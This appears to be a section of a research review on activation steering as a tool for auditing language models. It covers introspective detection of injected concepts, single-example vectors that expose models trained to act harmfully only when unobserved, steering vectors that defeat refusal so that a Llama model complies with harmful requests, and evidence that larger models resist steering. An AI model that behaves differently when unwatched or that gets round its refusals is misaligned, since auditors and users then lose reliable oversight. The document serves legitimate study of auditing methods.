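If a model can detect steering, an auditor who steers it to hide a test could reveal the test instead. Anthropic tested for such detection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers tell the model that they may insert a "thought" into its activations and ask whether it detects one. They compute a vector for a concept, usually from a pair of texts, and add it to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

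With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an inserted thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without steering, none of the production models falsely reported an inserted thought. If the true rate of false reports were 3%, there would be no false reports in 100 trials only about one time in 20.

The timing of the model's report matters most, because a steered model that keeps mentioning bridges could infer from its own text that something is wrong. In the successful trials, the model reported the thought before steering had affected any text it could read back. A prompt can't provide this test, because the model can read every word in it. Anthropic warns that the model may have invented many of the details it added, such as an emotional response when the concept was "shutdown".

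A "yes" can also have causes other than detection. The prompt may suggest that answer, or a large disturbance may make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Later researchers designed controls for these possibilities:

- *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compares changes to the activations with changes to the text.
- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes a condition in which a model reads a transcript of the conversation and judges whether an injection took place. The transcript contains no trace of the activations, so a model that answers "yes" just as often must be relying on the prompt.
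- *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes tests that steer only the tokens of one sentence, which makes it possible to check whether a model can locate the injection.

The wording of a prompt can hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts, as well as make it seem to have an ability it lacks. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into earlier parts of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied the injection, reporting it in only 0.3% of cases, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate in the model's answers rose to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

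Naming the concept was harder. With nine equally common concepts, perfect identification would give 3.17 bits of information. The model's answers gave 1.05 bits with the improved prompt and 0.61 without it. Some models can thus detect that someone has altered their activations and partly identify how, but this is far from accurate self-knowledge.

Steering has also helped researchers study how fine-tuned models describe their own habits. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* examines models trained to make risky choices, which can then describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering worked in roughly the same way on questions that tested the habit and on questions about it, which suggests that the model has no separate mechanism for self-awareness here. A single trained vector could also reproduce a habit that appeared only after a trigger, a kind of conditional behavior that Turner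 and colleagues had failed to produce in 2023.

### Vectors from a single example

Contrastive methods need examples of the behaviour they target, but an auditor looking for hidden misconduct may have seen only good behaviour. In 2025, researchers therefore tried optimising a vector on one example to make the model more likely to give a chosen answer or less likely to give its usual one. They then tested whether the vector had the same effect on other prompts.

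One test used Poser, a set of models that includes some trained to choose a harmful option only when a prompt implies that nobody is watching. Contrastive activation addition had failed to find a usable vector from prompts on which such a model behaved well, since both adding and subtracting the vector made it choose the harmful option. On one of these models, the best vector trained on a single well-behaved example did much better:

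| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Adding the vector where the model behaved well | 93.4% |
| Subtracting it where the model behaved badly | 83.4% |
| Subtracting it where the model behaved well | 1.1% |
| Adding it where the model behaved badly | 15.9% |

The first two figures should be high and the last two low. Subtracting the vector removed most of the bad behaviour, even though the researchers had used no examples of it.

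An auditor can't tell from such a vector whether a model is hiding something. The same researchers trained vectors on one example to overcome refusal in ordinary chat models, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then complied with 93.1% of a standard set of harmful requests, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in secret. Because optimisation can also make a well-behaved model misbehave, an audit would have to show that hidden misconduct is easier to bring out in the suspect model than in a comparable honest one. Results also depend on the training example. Of 24 refusal vectors for a small Gemma model, the best succeeded on 96.9% of the requests, but only three exceeded 70%.

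### Will newer models resist steering?

In 2026, the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argued that researchers should prepare for single-vector steering to fail, especially in tests where they try to hide from the model that it is being tested. A capable model can recover from weak steering, while strong steering damages its output. If the range of useful strengths between these limits shrinks as models improve, it may eventually disappear.

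The post describes an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl, while they could still solve five simple programming problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths that left them able to solve the problems, but the largest became incoherent before it gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, showed the same pattern.

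Stronger evidence comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which reports that models sometimes recover in the middle of an answer and return to the task while steering continues. The effect is real but rare. With ordinary prompts, it occurred in 3.8% of answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and in less than 1% from smaller models. Prompting the model to monitor itself made recovery four times as common. The researchers also found 26 SAE features involved in the recovery, and removing them reduced it by a quarter.

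Some other results suggest that steering has smaller effects in larger models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* found that contrastive activation addition became less effective as Llama 2 models grew. In Heidari and colleagues' tests, the larger Olmo model responded less than the smaller one. But they steered the larger model only at layers 22 to 40, compared with layers from 0 to 28 in the smaller one, so they may have missed the larger model's most responsive layers. The four papers that Wehner and colleagues reviewed on this question found no clear relationship with size.

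Replies to the forum post focused on its method. A known fact may be unusually hard to override because large models store it redundantly across many layers, whereas a belief such as "this is a test" is an uncertain guess from context. One commenter recommended steering at more layers. Another reported that a method that steers through the structure of the weights showed no obvious decline from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The post's author accepted much of this and attributed most of the absolute difficulty to the choice of a false fact and perhaps to a lack of skill, but still worried most about the trend across model sizes.

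In another experiment that supports the critics, researchers suppressed SAE features for test recognition in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the model's behaviour changed without its answers breaking down. Steering the same model with features for an intent to murder often made its answers break down. Whether a large model can be steered evidently depends on the concept and the vector as well as the model's size.

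Anthropic's tests are more relevant to the newest models, and in those tests steering still changed behaviour at least into the spring of 2026. Larger models probably resist some simple vectors more, but there is little evidence that steering generally fails on them. If models became better at recovering from steering, that would still complicate audits, because a steered model that continues to behave well might be honest or might have overcome the steering. Auditors can partly distinguish these cases by checking whether the internal representation stayed suppressed until the end of the answer.

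### Use in products

No developer appears to have documented running a mainstream chatbot with steering vectors for ordinary users. The closest examples were Golden Gate Claude, a one-day demonstration, and Google DeepMind's abandoned Gemini project. In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, a service that let developers steer open Llama models using SAE features, but the launch does not show that any widely used product came to depend on steering.

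Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, plausibly argues that a company that owns a model has little reason to steer it each time it runs, because the company can train it to behave as intended. Its customers might find steering more useful, but they usually have no access to the activations. Developers may steer models internally without announcing it, so the lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that they don't.

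Steering's effects can also be hard to predict, which is a practical reason for caution. In tests of Mythos Preview, strengthening vectors for negative emotions reportedly made the model take fewer destructive actions, which few people would have guessed from the vectors' names. Such a surprise is useful in research, but a company would have to rule out many others before leaving the vector on for every customer.
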